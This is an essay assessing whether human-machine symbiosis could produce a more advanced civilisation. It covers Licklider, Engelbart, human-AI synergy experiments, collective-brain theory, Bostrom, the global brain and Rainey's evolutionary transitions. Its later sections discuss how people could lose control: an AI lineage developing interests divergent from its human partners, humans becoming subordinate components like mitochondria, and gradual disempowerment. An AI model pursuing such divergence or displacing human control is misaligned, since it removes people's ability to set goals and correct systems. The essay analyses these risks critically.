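# Human-machine symbiosis as a path to a more advanced civilisation: the arguments and the evidence

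## The proposal, its origins and its assumptions

Human-machine symbiosis is a close partnership in which people and machines each supply something the other lacks and the joint system does the thinking. The idea that such partnerships could raise collective intelligence is more than sixty years old. Collective intelligence is the ability of a group, with its tools and rules, to solve problems and make decisions. On this view, a civilisation with more of it would advance faster.

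The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the American engineer Douglas Engelbart developed the founding versions of the proposal in the early 1960s. Licklider wrote mainly about a person thinking with a computer, while Engelbart started with the individual worker and went on to whole organisations. Critics object that people in such a partnership give up control, and that faster thinking only moves the bottleneck, the slowest necessary step, to another part of the process. Neither objection would have surprised the founders much, since Licklider expected machines to outgrow the partnership eventually, and Engelbart suspected that getting society to adopt better methods might be harder than inventing them.

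### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) took his model from the fig tree and its wasp. The tree cannot reproduce unless the wasp pollinates it, and the wasp, whose larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, has no other source of food. Biologists call this close union of two dissimilar organisms symbiosis. The dissimilarity matters as much as the closeness, because two partners with the same abilities would have little to offer each other.

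Licklider placed symbiosis between two existing arrangements. In one, which he called "mechanically extended man" after a phrase of the engineer J. D. North, the operator supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine only extends the operator's reach or eyesight. In the other, engineers tried to automate a task completely, fell short, and left people to do the rest. Licklider suggested that North might call the results "humanly extended machines", and he saw them in the large computer-centred control systems of his day, where the remaining staff mainly helped the machine. A present-day example is a warehouse worker who walks wherever a scanner directs because a robot would cost more. An observer could easily mistake this for a partnership, since a person and a computer share a workstation in both. The two differ in who works out what the problem is, and an employer can change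 that without changing any of the equipment.

Computers in 1960 handled only problems that somebody had already fully formulated. A programmer had to foresee every alternative, and an unforeseen one halted the program. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and gets a twenty-foot sheet of numbers next week, after the battle is over. He wanted computers to help people earlier, while they were still working out the question, and to work fast enough to keep up with events.

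Licklider could find no time-and-motion study of scientific work, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded his own. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think: searching for information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. At one point he needed to compare six experimental results on how well listeners understand speech against noise, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. He calculated for several hours to make the results comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

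This is thin evidence. Licklider was both the only subject and the observer, he soon found that keeping records was the main thing he did, and he said himself that the sampling was inadequate. The figure also measures only the hours spent, not their value; someone who plots a graph by hand may learn things about the data that they would miss in a finished graph. Even taken at face value, the figure limits how much a machine could have helped. If it had done all the preparation instantly, the other 15 per cent of his time would have remained, and he would have worked a little under seven times faster. Theorists of bottlenecks have generalised this limit on speed-up. His remark about the choice of problems is perhaps more important, since a scientist free of clerical limits might attempt different work, which a ratio of hours would not measure.

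He based a division of labour on this record and on a comparison of human and machine abilities. People are slow and error-prone but flexible, and can reprogram themselves as circumstances change, while computers are fast and accurate but inflexible. People would therefore set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the very improbable situations that no program covers. The machine would turn hypotheses into testable models, run them against data, simulate, plot, and do the clerical work that fills the time between decisions. It would also have a "clearly secondary" role in diagnosis and pattern recognition.

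A recent study follows that scheme only in part. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to do nearly all the work of pooling experiments on people working with generative AI. The researchers fixed the question, the eligibility criteria and the main analyses in advance. The agents then screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers, accepted 420 and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. People still set the goals and criteria, as Licklider wanted. But deciding whether a paper is relevant and what its experiment actually compared also takes judgement, and people only spot-checked those decisions.

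Licklider did not expect symbiosis to be permanent. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and that machines would in due course outdo the brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human. He conceded the distant future of thinking to machines alone and claimed only the interim for symbiosis. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. By Licklider's arithmetic, that left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He was sure only that they would be the most creative years in intellectual history. So wide a range makes the forecast almost impossible to disprove. Because he expected symbiosis to be temporary, anyone who proposes it as a lasting design for civilisation needs an argument that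 he never supplied.

He also looked forward to computers that would accept a goal instead of a list of steps and work out how to reach it. In the same year, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who state a fast machine's purpose badly may be unable to stop it in time.

### Engelbart's system

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He had in mind diplomats, executives, lawyers and designers as much as scientists. He doubted that a lack of native intelligence held these people back, and he attributed ability to a system of which the person is one part.

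Culture adds four things to what people are born with. Artefacts are physical objects, including tools for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers. Language is the set of concepts and symbols a person uses to divide up the world. Methodology covers procedures and strategies, and training gives a person the skill to use the other three effectively. Engelbart called the whole an H-LAM/T system: a human with language, artefacts and methodology, and the training to use them. Changing any one part alters how useful the others are. His example was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that could pick up lines from old drafts and retype them. At first it saves the writer some copying. Soon she drafts more freely because rearranging text is so easy, and then she starts to keep files and follow procedures that would previously have been too much trouble. Most of the gain comes from these new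 habits, so a firm that buys the machine without changing how its people work will miss most of the benefit.

Engelbart located the system's intelligence in the organisation of its parts rather than in any single part. He credited the phrase "intelligence amplification" to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, and accepted it on the understanding that the whole system becomes more capable while the person's native intelligence stays the same.

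As evidence, Engelbart described in *Augmenting Human Intellect* what happened when a pencil was tied to a brick. Writing with it was slower and less precise, hurried letters had to be larger, and the arm soon tired. He reasoned that if this had been humanity's best pen, people would have kept quite different records, and commerce and government would have developed differently. The demonstration shows that worse tools hold thinking back. It doesn't measure how much a tool better than the pencil would improve thinking, and those gains might run out sooner.

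Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces a lasting split to the two founders, with Licklider treating the computer as a colleague and Engelbart treating it as a tool. Tong sees the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman as Engelbart's modern heir, because he wants designers to build "supertools" and stop describing computers as teammates. This account is partly right, since Licklider did write of thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague. But Tong calls the partnership "co-equal", which goes further than Licklider, who kept the goals and the final judgement for people. Engelbart's tool was not always passive either. In one of his imagined scenes, a researcher starts a procedure for defining a new concept, and the computer then asks the questions while he answers them. He remarks cheerfully that the computer is now "in the executive seat". Both founders assumed that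 a person would remain in charge, but neither gave much thought to how to ensure this.

### Collective IQ and improving the improvers

The 1962 framework dealt mostly with individuals. Engelbart later turned to groups and called their ability "Collective IQ". *A Call to Action* defines this as a group's capability for dealing with complex, urgent problems: perceiving them, bringing in the people they affect, finding and choosing solutions, carrying them out, and adjusting when something goes wrong. Despite the name, the definition comes with no test that would produce a score. It is also so broad that it includes carrying solutions out, so a group with a higher Collective IQ makes faster progress almost by definition. The difficulty is all in the earlier claim that better machines would raise Collective IQ.

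Engelbart thought a group's capability depended on both its tools and its "human system" of roles, rules, values, vocabulary and ways of cooperating. Better machines alone would therefore not be enough, and he wanted the two systems to develop together. *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (Engelbart, 2002) gives an example of what happens when they do not. Members of the Global Disaster Information Network, a consortium of emergency-response organisations, found computers and the internet very useful. Yet they still struggled to share maps, weather reports and news of who was doing what across their separate systems, and they could not coordinate a response through a chaotic flow of e-mail.

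Engelbart's strategy for doing better, which he called bootstrapping, was for people who build tools for solving hard problems to use each new tool at once in their own work, since building such tools is itself a hard problem. In 1962 he proposed starting with four to six programmers, who would develop aids for the kind of programming their research required. Later he described three levels of activity. An organisation's ordinary work is A, efforts to improve that work are B, and efforts to improve B are C. In a hospital, treating patients is A and introducing better records is B. If several hospitals compare how their record projects succeed or fail, and change how they run the next ones, they are doing C. Engelbart expected the returns on money spent on C to multiply through B into A, like compound interest. He admitted that returns on B eventually fall off, and the same could happen to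 C.

The best evidence for the strategy is Engelbart's own laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute, which in the 1960s produced the mouse and a working system that combined windows, linked documents and shared screens. Christina Engelbart's *On Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ* attributes these inventions to the bootstrapping method. The method may well have helped, but this was one laboratory with a hand-picked staff, no comparable group worked without the method, and the account comes from the keeper of Engelbart's legacy. Engelbart had advised against careful experiments at the outset because he thought any real gains would be obvious within a year or so. The system reached outside organisations before its funders withdrew. In 2002, after fifty years of work on the problem, he still thought computing had not made good progress towards helping groups think together. He had half expected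 this, writing in 1962 that by the time the tools existed, getting people to apply them to society's worst problems might be "the most critical problem of all".

### Three forms of coupling

People use the word "symbiosis" for quite different arrangements, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

With everyday tools such as spreadsheets, search engines and chatbots, a person consults a machine and decides what to do with the output. The coupling is loose because the user can ignore the answer or close the program.

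Machines are harder to stop using when they are built into institutions. When a bank's software scores every loan application before an officer opens it, neither the officer nor the applicant can opt out of the score. Rules, job descriptions and records keep the machine in use. Licklider knew of an early case, the American air-defence system SAGE, whose computers already suggested courses of action to their operators. The most ambitious forms of the proposal also involve institutions, and extend to the idea of a collective superintelligence, a network of people and machines that would far outperform any present organisation.

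A brain implant is the closest physical coupling. It links person and machine through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it. Neither founder asked for one. Licklider hoped to see brains and computers "coupled together very tightly", but the requirements he listed were shared computer time, better memory, easier languages, a screen that two partners could draw on and, perhaps, speech recognition. Engelbart came nearer to the reasoning behind implants in his 2002 lecture. He argued that a narrow channel between person and machine keeps the two apart and pushes the system towards automation, while a wide one, able to pick up even facial expression or heart rate, would draw more of the person in. A wider channel helps only if the channel is what slows the work. In Licklider's record of his own hours, it mostly was not. He lost his time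 to searching, calculating and plotting, and only the hours he spent instructing an assistant look like trouble in getting thoughts out of his head.

### What "more advanced" could mean

A civilisation might count as more advanced because it knows more, can produce more, is better at solving problems its members share, or chooses more wisely among the things it could do. Supporters of symbiosis tend to hope for all four, but a civilisation can gain some without the others.

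Engelbart's case for his programme depended on one such gap. He wrote in 1962 that population and output were growing, but that the complexity of human problems and the urgency of solving them were growing faster. Such a society becomes richer but less able to cope. If machines raise output, and greater output brings more tightly connected problems, productive power may grow even further beyond society's ability to manage it. Knowledge can also grow without becoming available to those who need it. Engelbart complained in 2002 that American legislators were passing stricter laws to protect the value of copies just as the cost of copying information had fallen to nothing.

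In *Toward Boosting Our Collective IQ*, a collection of writings from the 1990s, Engelbart (2011) promises that the company or nation that pursues Collective IQ most aggressively will come out far ahead of its counterparts. This may be a sound way to recruit companies and nations, but it is a weaker argument about civilisation, because rivals who get better at outdoing each other do not necessarily get better at solving the problems they share.

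Wisdom is the hardest quality to fit into the proposal. A group could score highly on every item in Engelbart's definition of Collective IQ while pursuing a terrible aim. Licklider's scheme leaves the choice of aims to people and helps them only by giving them more time to think. Experiments provide little evidence on this either, since most measure the accuracy, speed or quality of a task over a short period. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled estimates do not establish how collaboration affects learning, skill retention or organisational performance, let alone anything larger.

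### The argument and its five assumptions

The proposal can be stated as a chain of reasoning that rests on five assumptions, and its conclusion needs all of them. People and machines are good at different things, so together they think better than people do now (complementarity). Teams and institutions can organise this joint work without losing the gain (integration). Better thinking leads to faster progress (conversion) towards ends that people have chosen (control), and continues to do so as machines improve (durability).

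Complementarity is the assumption that people and machines have different strengths, so that combining them adds something. Whether a combination has added anything depends on the comparison, and researchers use two. Augmentation means that a person working with a machine does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone. If H is the person's score, M the machine's and HM the score of the two together, then

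- augmentation requires HM > H;
- synergy requires HM > max(H, M).

Synergy therefore always includes augmentation, but augmentation often occurs without synergy. Engelbart used the related biological term "synergism" for a total effect greater than the sum of the separate effects. Synergy as defined here is a weaker requirement, since the pair only has to outperform the better of its two members.

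Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate the difference between synergy and augmentation with an experiment that used the same screen layout, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI system on different tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent, which is synergy. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. The AI augmented the people by 14 points, but it was more accurate without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task also know better when to overrule it, a hypothesis that fits both results.

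On average, experiments with generative AI published up to 2026 find augmentation but no synergy. The averages cover very different tasks, and only a small share of the experiments tested the AI alone, which is necessary to detect synergy. The averages also leave out tasks that neither partner could do alone. Comparing the pair with either partner alone makes no sense for these tasks, yet complementarity might be strongest in them.

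Augmentation is a high enough standard for the proposal where law, ethics or safety requires a person to take part. It would also be enough to make a civilisation more capable than it is today. But without synergy, the machine alone would do the job better still, so performance could not be the reason for keeping a person in the partnership.

The integration assumption is that when machines are built into teams and institutions, the gains exceed the extra work of coordination. This can fail even when each pair of human and machine works well. For example, five lawyers might each use software to draft the same contract in half the usual time, then spend the hours they saved reconciling their five versions.

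Conversion is the assumption that faster or better thinking leads to faster progress, and that its results are not held up at a later step. A town council that gets a sound flood plan in a day instead of a year must still buy the land, settle the lawsuits and pour the concrete, so the flood wall may not be finished nearly a year earlier.

The proposal assumes that people stay in control, meaning that they continue to set the goals and can correct or stop the system. A driver who follows a navigation program has this control as long as she can choose another destination, notice a wrong turning and find her way with the program off. She may lose the last of these abilities through disuse without deciding to give it up, and on an ordinary day she would have no sign of the loss.

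The fifth assumption, durability, is that the other four will still hold as machines improve. Suppose a bookkeeper checks a program's entries. As long as she catches more mistakes than she introduces, the two together do better than either alone. Once the program makes fewer mistakes than she does, and she can't tell which of its entries to doubt, her corrections make the accounts worse. The pair then resembles the hotel review case rather than the bird case. Her employer might still keep her on so that somebody can answer for the books, but he would be accepting less accurate accounts in exchange for control. A competitor who dropped the check would have cheaper and better accounts until the program made a mistake that only a person would have noticed.

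## The theory that linked people and machines form a larger intelligence

The proposal is about whole societies, not just pairs like a bookkeeper and her program. It needs an explanation of how millions of people, most of whom never meet, could think better together than apart, and of what machines would add. Researchers in cultural evolution have the most developed explanation, and the only one with much evidence behind it. Other writers have described organisations that become superintelligent, an internet that works as the planet's brain, and a merger of people and AI into a single evolving organism.

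### The collective brain

*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) credits inventions to the society around the inventor, rather than to the inventor as people usually do. Members of a society copy one another and so act together as a "collective brain". At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan succeeded commercially. Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, after both had read Thomas Malthus and travelled among islands. Luck also plays a part. Percy Spencer discovered the basis of the microwave oven when radar equipment melted a chocolate bar in his pocket, but the accident was useful only because he knew enough to understand what it meant.

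On this account three things set the pace of invention. Sociality is the number of people available to learn from and how well connected they are. Transmission fidelity is how much of a skill survives copying, and transmission variance is how much the copies differ from each other. Henrich had put all three into a simple model in 2004. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, a few do better through luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the person whom the next generation copies. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

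Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is the spread of the copies, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. The constant comes from the probability distribution that Henrich chose. Skill increases when the result is positive and decreases when it is negative. For example, if α is five times β, a group needs about 83 learners to maintain a skill. A smaller group gradually loses it, even though nobody in the group has become less clever. If better teaching reduces α by a fifth, about 31 learners are enough.

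Several kinds of evidence fit the model. On Pacific islands, larger and better-connected populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Patents rise faster than population as cities grow. In three sets of laboratory experiments, skill at difficult tasks built up over successive "generations" of participants when newcomers could learn from several predecessors. Muthukrishna and his co-workers also started with a generation of experts, and found that skill fell faster and settled at a lower level when each newcomer had fewer people to copy. The experiments are better evidence of cause than the patent data, since inventive people may move to large cities, but the experiments use small, artificial tasks.

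### The dispute over small populations

Much of the argument about this theory concerns Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 10,000 to 12,000 years ago, and Henrich designed his model to explain why the islanders' technology then seemed to become simpler. He reasoned that they had too few people to learn from and so lost the harder skills.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this. The bone point is the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and a person can make one by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The islanders went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that learners copy the best performer. Children in small societies learn mostly from their parents,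 they argue, and simulations in which people copy only their parents, or only the majority, show no link between population and skill. They found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the riskiness of the environment. Only two found the predicted link, and neither had allowed for specialisation, which tends to increase with population and could produce the same pattern.

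Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that a little copying of the best is enough. If learners do it only a fraction p of the time and otherwise copy their parents, the change in skill becomes

Δz = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

so skill rises or falls more slowly, but in the same direction. They also object that a census counts the wrong thing. What matters is the number of people who share information, and a small band in regular contact with its neighbours belongs to a much larger population than its own. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

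The algebra resolves the complaint about parents if people sometimes copy people other than their parents, and Henrich and colleagues cite studies of foragers who do. Their point about the census is reasonable too, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because archaeologists can seldom measure who talked to whom. Tasmania remains a weak example, and it matters less for a proposal about AI than for archaeology, since no industrial society is short of people to copy.

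*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022), which Muthukrishna co-wrote, revised the theory so that it no longer treats more connection as always better. In a group that is too large or too tightly connected, people spend their time coordinating, or they conform and stop producing different ideas. Accurate copying can also reduce variety. Variety can hinder a group too, because people with nothing in common struggle to work together. So a group's size and connectedness, the accuracy of its copying, and its variety can each slow invention as well as speed it up.

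### What a machine could change

A machine could raise sociality by giving people access to the ideas of strangers. Someone who asks a chatbot about soil chemistry is drawing indirectly on thousands of authors, some of whom wrote in languages she can't read. Counting the machines as additional learners would probably do less. The formula treats every learner as a separate try, but a million copies of one program will tend to make the same mistakes and miss the same opportunities. Even if the million machines were all different, the gain would be limited because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of learners, N. Going from a thousand learners to a million only doubles ln N.

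Fidelity looks more promising. Software can be copied between computers without loss, and a patient tutor might reduce the loss between people. Such help is needed because the more a society knows, the longer its members take to learn it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues repeat an observation by Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, that students without a doctorate typically learn no mathematics developed after 1900. A machine could store the rest and supply it on request. But people who only ever receive answers do not learn the skill themselves, and cannot keep it going without the machine.

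AI systems could raise or lower variance. A program might suggest combinations from fields that a researcher has never read, or it might give everyone the same usual answer, and experiments on groups have measured some loss of diversity. In the model, such a loss would lower β. In a population of a million, a 10% fall in β reduces the gain in skill as much as losing about three-quarters of the population would. This result comes from a very simple formula, and nobody has measured β for a modern economy. Still, it is a reason to worry more about whether AI systems make people think alike than about how many systems there are.

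The machines may be better used to explain specialists' findings to one another. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues model a group whose members have limited capacity and several fields to learn. If each member learns one field, the group has deep skill, but its members find it hard to coordinate because they have no knowledge in common. They coordinate easily if everyone learns every field, but then they know very little about each. A machine that could explain a kidney specialist's findings to a heart specialist, and vice versa, would let the group keep its variety with less confusion. That would directly support the proposal's integration assumption, as long as the explanations were accurate, which neither specialist would be well placed to judge.

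### Bostrom's collective superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any present cognitive system. *SRG 4*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, lists ways organisations get closer to this: better communication channels, well-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures, and mechanisms for pooling information. Bostrom considered the internet as a whole a candidate for collective superintelligence, but was much more sceptical about brain implants.

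He illustrated the idea with a planet that has a million times the Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, such a planet would have 700,000 of them alive at once. One objection is that Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million inhabitants, and the number of Newtons has not obviously kept pace with the number of scientists since. The easy discoveries may already have been made, or institutions may fail to notice and spread the good ones. Adding minds does not seem to add discoveries in proportion, and much depends on how the minds are organised. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, similarly credit political, legal and scientific institutions with turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds".

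Bostrom did not think a more intelligent society would necessarily be wiser. He took wisdom to mean getting the important things approximately right. An organisation of superbly coordinated experts might run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, yet neglect the risks to its own survival, grow explosively for a while and then collapse. Engelbart's Collective IQ also left out wisdom in this sense, and most of the listed improvements only help a group solve a problem that somebody has already chosen. Better ways of pooling information will give a ministry a more accurate forecast of traffic on a new motorway, but they won't help it decide whether it should have considered trains instead.

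Another objection is that people would contribute little to such an intelligence. In the discussion below *SRG 4*, one reader argued that a team of people with steadily improving AI has no upper limit to its intelligence, and that such teams could keep the development of AI under control. A second reader answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first conceded this, but replied that people could still cover the machine's weak areas, and that its abilities would go unused without human initiative.

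This exchange was informal, but it identifies a real difficulty. As long as both partners are necessary, it makes little sense to ask which supplies most of the intelligence, just as nobody can say whether the pilot or the engine contributes more to a flight. The test for synergy is more useful because it shows how far performance falls when the machine works alone. If that loss shrinks every year, the claim that people cover the machine's weak areas is becoming less convincing. Initiative might still be a good reason to keep people involved, but it concerns control rather than performance. According to the reading group's summary, most paths to superintelligence, including those that begin with people, probably lead to machine superintelligence eventually.

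### The global brain

The global brain hypothesis describes a system without managers, whereas Bostrom's organisations have them, at least to begin with. On this view, the internet joins people and their machines into a single information-processing system that increasingly works as the planet's nervous system. Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982, and Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, later tried to turn the idea into a scientific theory.

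Heylighen compared web pages to neurons and the links between them to synapses. In 1996 he and Johan Bollen proposed algorithms that would let the web learn from its users and reorganise itself. Links that many people followed would become stronger, much as connections in a brain strengthen with use. His wider theory drew on the physicist and cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, who described evolution as a series of "metasystem transitions", in which several systems come under a new level of control and start to work as one. Reflexes control an animal's movements, for example, and learning in turn controls its reflexes. The global brain would be a further level, above the individual human mind.

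Supporters say that the global brain would be spread across the network, so that nobody could command it. It could still form a new level of control, just as prices in a market steer thousands of producers without a director. But nobody chooses a market's outcome either, and a society that dislikes the outcome has to intervene from outside, usually by law. If the network had absorbed law and government as well, society would have no outside means of intervening. The hypothesis is therefore hard to reconcile with the assumption that people will go on setting the goals.

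Critics have feared mass surveillance and a loss of individual freedom and diversity. Heylighen and other supporters expect the opposite, because a network of people thinks well only if its members stay independent and different. That is a good argument that the network would need diversity, but it might still fail to preserve it, just as a fishing fleet needs fish but can still overfish.

### Weyl's older superintelligences

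Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues that superintelligence arrived thousands of years ago. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk in which he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can all do things no person can do alone. He regards AI as another way to map and extend human relationships. In his view, building it as a separate machine makes it dangerous, because it then lacks the feedback that keeps a system stable, and less useful, because it has no place in production or in people's shared life.

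Weyl's main example was kaizen, a method of continuous improvement that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. Managers could not teach every worker everything about making a car, so they gave each worker the information about the wider process that seemed most relevant to their job. Workers who understood how their step fitted in were better able to improve it. Weyl also stressed common knowledge, which people have when they all know something and all know that the others know it. Everybody can see that the emperor in the story has no clothes, but it becomes common knowledge only when the child laughs. Weyl thinks censorship in China and divisive social media in the West both damage common knowledge. As a remedy he pointed to Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that sorts opinions into clusters and shows where apparently opposed groups agree.

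Weyl and Bostrom disagree partly because they define superintelligence differently. Weyl calls a system superintelligent if it can do what individuals cannot. Bostrom reserves the term for a system that would vastly outperform everything that exists now, including every corporation and state, so none of Weyl's examples meets his definition. Weyl's practical claim about feedback doesn't depend on which definition is used. Kaizen supports that claim up to a point, but the illustration comes from car factories and involves no AI. Weyl's examples also raise a doubt that he did not intend. Corporations consist of people and still sometimes pursue aims that few of their employees would choose, so having people inside a system gives it feedback but doesn't guarantee that they control it.

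Under all four theories, better links between people and machines should make societies more capable, so a rise in output would not show which theory is right. The table lists some observations that would distinguish between them.

| Theory | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective brain | Groups with more varied and better-linked sources of ideas invent more, and lose skills when they lose those links | Changes in links or variety make no difference among groups of similar wealth and schooling |
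| Bostrom's collective superintelligence | An organisation or network vastly outperforms all existing ones in many unrelated fields | Better tools and incentives keep bringing only modest gains, or gains in a few narrow fields |
| Global brain | The network takes over coordination from firms and states, and gets better at it with nobody in charge | A few companies or governments direct the systems that do the coordinating |
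| Weyl's view | AI systems that receive steady feedback from the people they affect are safer and more useful | Systems that run apart from people prove just as safe and productive |

The collective brain version is the easiest to test, because an experimenter could give some groups a single AI system and others several different ones, then count the distinct solutions each group finds. Bostrom's version is the hardest to refute, because he set no date by which such an organisation should appear.

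### When parts become one individual

Biologists have a more exact idea of how parts become a whole. In a major evolutionary transition in individuality, things that once reproduced separately come to reproduce as parts of a larger unit. Genes joined into chromosomes in this way, and single cells into animals and plants. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) separates unions of relatives from unions of unrelated partners because they face different difficulties. The cells of a body are relatives, and their main problem is to organise a life cycle in which the whole body reproduces. Cells with a nucleus began as a union of two unrelated microbes. Unrelated partners must also align their reproductive interests and pass on the partnership itself.

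Shared reproduction and heredity are necessary because natural selection can improve a whole only if wholes differ, have offspring and pass on their differences. A surgeon and her robot may work as one in the operating theatre, but they do not reproduce as a pair. The hospital trains the next surgeon and buys the next robot separately, so nothing that made one pair good is inherited by the next. Even Licklider's fig tree and wasp each produce only their own kind, and biologists count them as two organisms.

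A new evolutionary individual need not be a new intelligence. An oak tree is an evolutionary individual but does not think, and a research team thinks together although it has no offspring. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a union of people and AI would need to count as a single mind, even if it already had some properties of an evolutionary individual. The biology can still show how a close partnership might change the standing of its members.

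### Rainey's three routes

The idea that people and AI might undergo such a transition is recent. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argued that it required only a simple rule, that algorithms pass from parents' AI devices to their children's. In 2025 he and Michael Hochberg of the Santa Fe Institute proposed that people could become components of a larger individual that AI coordinates. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), people shape AI, AI increasingly shapes what people think and do, and in time AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". Rainey and Hochberg thought it hard to predict whether the result would be adaptive. They wanted people to study earlier transitions in order to steer this one and keep their agency.

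Mutual influence is not yet reproduction, however, and in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* Rainey distinguishes three routes by what gets copied.

On the first route, AI systems persist and keep changing but do not reproduce. Today's language models broadly fit this description, since their makers retrain and update them. Such systems could change how selection acts on people by affecting who has children and how many. They would not create a new individual, because no combination of person and machine would leave descendants. Rainey allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems.

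The second route begins with AI systems that do reproduce, vary and evolve as lineages. People could then form partnerships with them like those between unrelated microbes. If the two came to depend on each other reliably, selection could favour traits of the partnership as a whole, and a new individual might result. Rainey expects the problems usual in such partnerships, since an independent AI lineage could develop interests that differ from those of its human partners. The partnership would need a way to punish or exclude partners that cheated.

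A new individual could also arise on the third route, where AI never has an independent life. Society gives each child an AI system derived from its parents' systems, including what those systems learned from the parents. The combination of person and machine then has parents and offspring, and families with a more successful combination may leave more descendants. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for what he calls an autogenic transition, in which a lineage produces the new component from within itself. He points out that parents already hand down devices, subscriptions and settings.

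Updates are an obstacle. If a manufacturer replaces every child's inherited assistant with the latest version, the assistant comes almost entirely from the company rather than the parents, and most differences between families disappear. The families' own data might survive the change, but for evolution to act on them, they would have to influence how many children people had over many generations. A human generation lasts more than twenty years, and AI systems change far faster than that. Rainey's 2023 claim that some of these transitions are "imminently realizable" is therefore plausible for the rule of inheritance but much less so for its evolutionary results. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), an account from his own institution, notes that the new paper does not predict such a transition.

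Rainey's example of businesses does not depend on waiting for human generations to pass. Firms vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. An AI system might hold all of a firm's routines, knowledge, training and decision methods. If the owners could copy that system to a new site, where it recruited and trained new staff, the new firm would resemble the old one as a child resembles a parent. Competition would favour firms that copied themselves reliably, and these would tend to hire and keep people who followed the system's instructions. A restaurant chain with a thick operating manual works a little like this. Researchers could test for the change by checking whether new branches inherit their parent's peculiarities, and whether employees who depart from the system's instructions leave sooner than those who don't.

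*Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023) describes a proposal by Andersson and Czárán that a human transition happened more than half a million years ago, when a closed group of people, together with its culture, became a kind of organism. The same introduction treats such ideas as speculative because it is hard to judge a description of a level of life above one's own. Rainey's routes are also hard to judge for this reason, but he insists on reproduction and heredity, which at least gives an observer something definite to look for.

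### Mitochondria and transmissible cancers

All animals and plants descend from the most famous union of unrelated partners, in which an ancient archaeon, a single-celled microbe, joined with a bacterium. This seems encouraging for supporters of symbiosis, because neither partner could have produced anything like that alone, but the two did not share control. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The bacterium lost most of its genome and became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy.

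According to Rainey, the parts lose autonomy in every known transition. Genes in a chromosome no longer replicate on their own, and most cells in a body leave reproduction to the germ line. The partner that starts a union does not necessarily end up in charge of it. Once selection acts on the whole, a part's origin makes no difference, so having invented AI would not protect people. They could become essential but subordinate, as mitochondria are in cells.

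In evolutionary terms, the bacterium did well, and its descendants live in almost every complex cell on Earth. Unlike the bacterium, people have plans that a merger could frustrate. A civilisation in which people were essential but subordinate might know and produce more than any before it, but it would not meet the proposal's assumption that people stay in control. The comparison therefore supports the claim that close partnerships can produce something more advanced, but undermines the hope that the partners will keep their position.

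The analogy with biological mergers has limits. Biologists who study these transitions look at partnerships that ended in a full merger, but many close partnerships never do. Figs and wasps, for example, depend on each other completely but have stayed separate. Microbes also could not foresee a merger or agree on its terms, whereas people can make laws about who may copy an AI system or whether its users can leave it. But avoiding a biological merger would not be enough to keep people in control. Machines could replace them in running economies and states, a process known as gradual disempowerment, without any biological inheritance.

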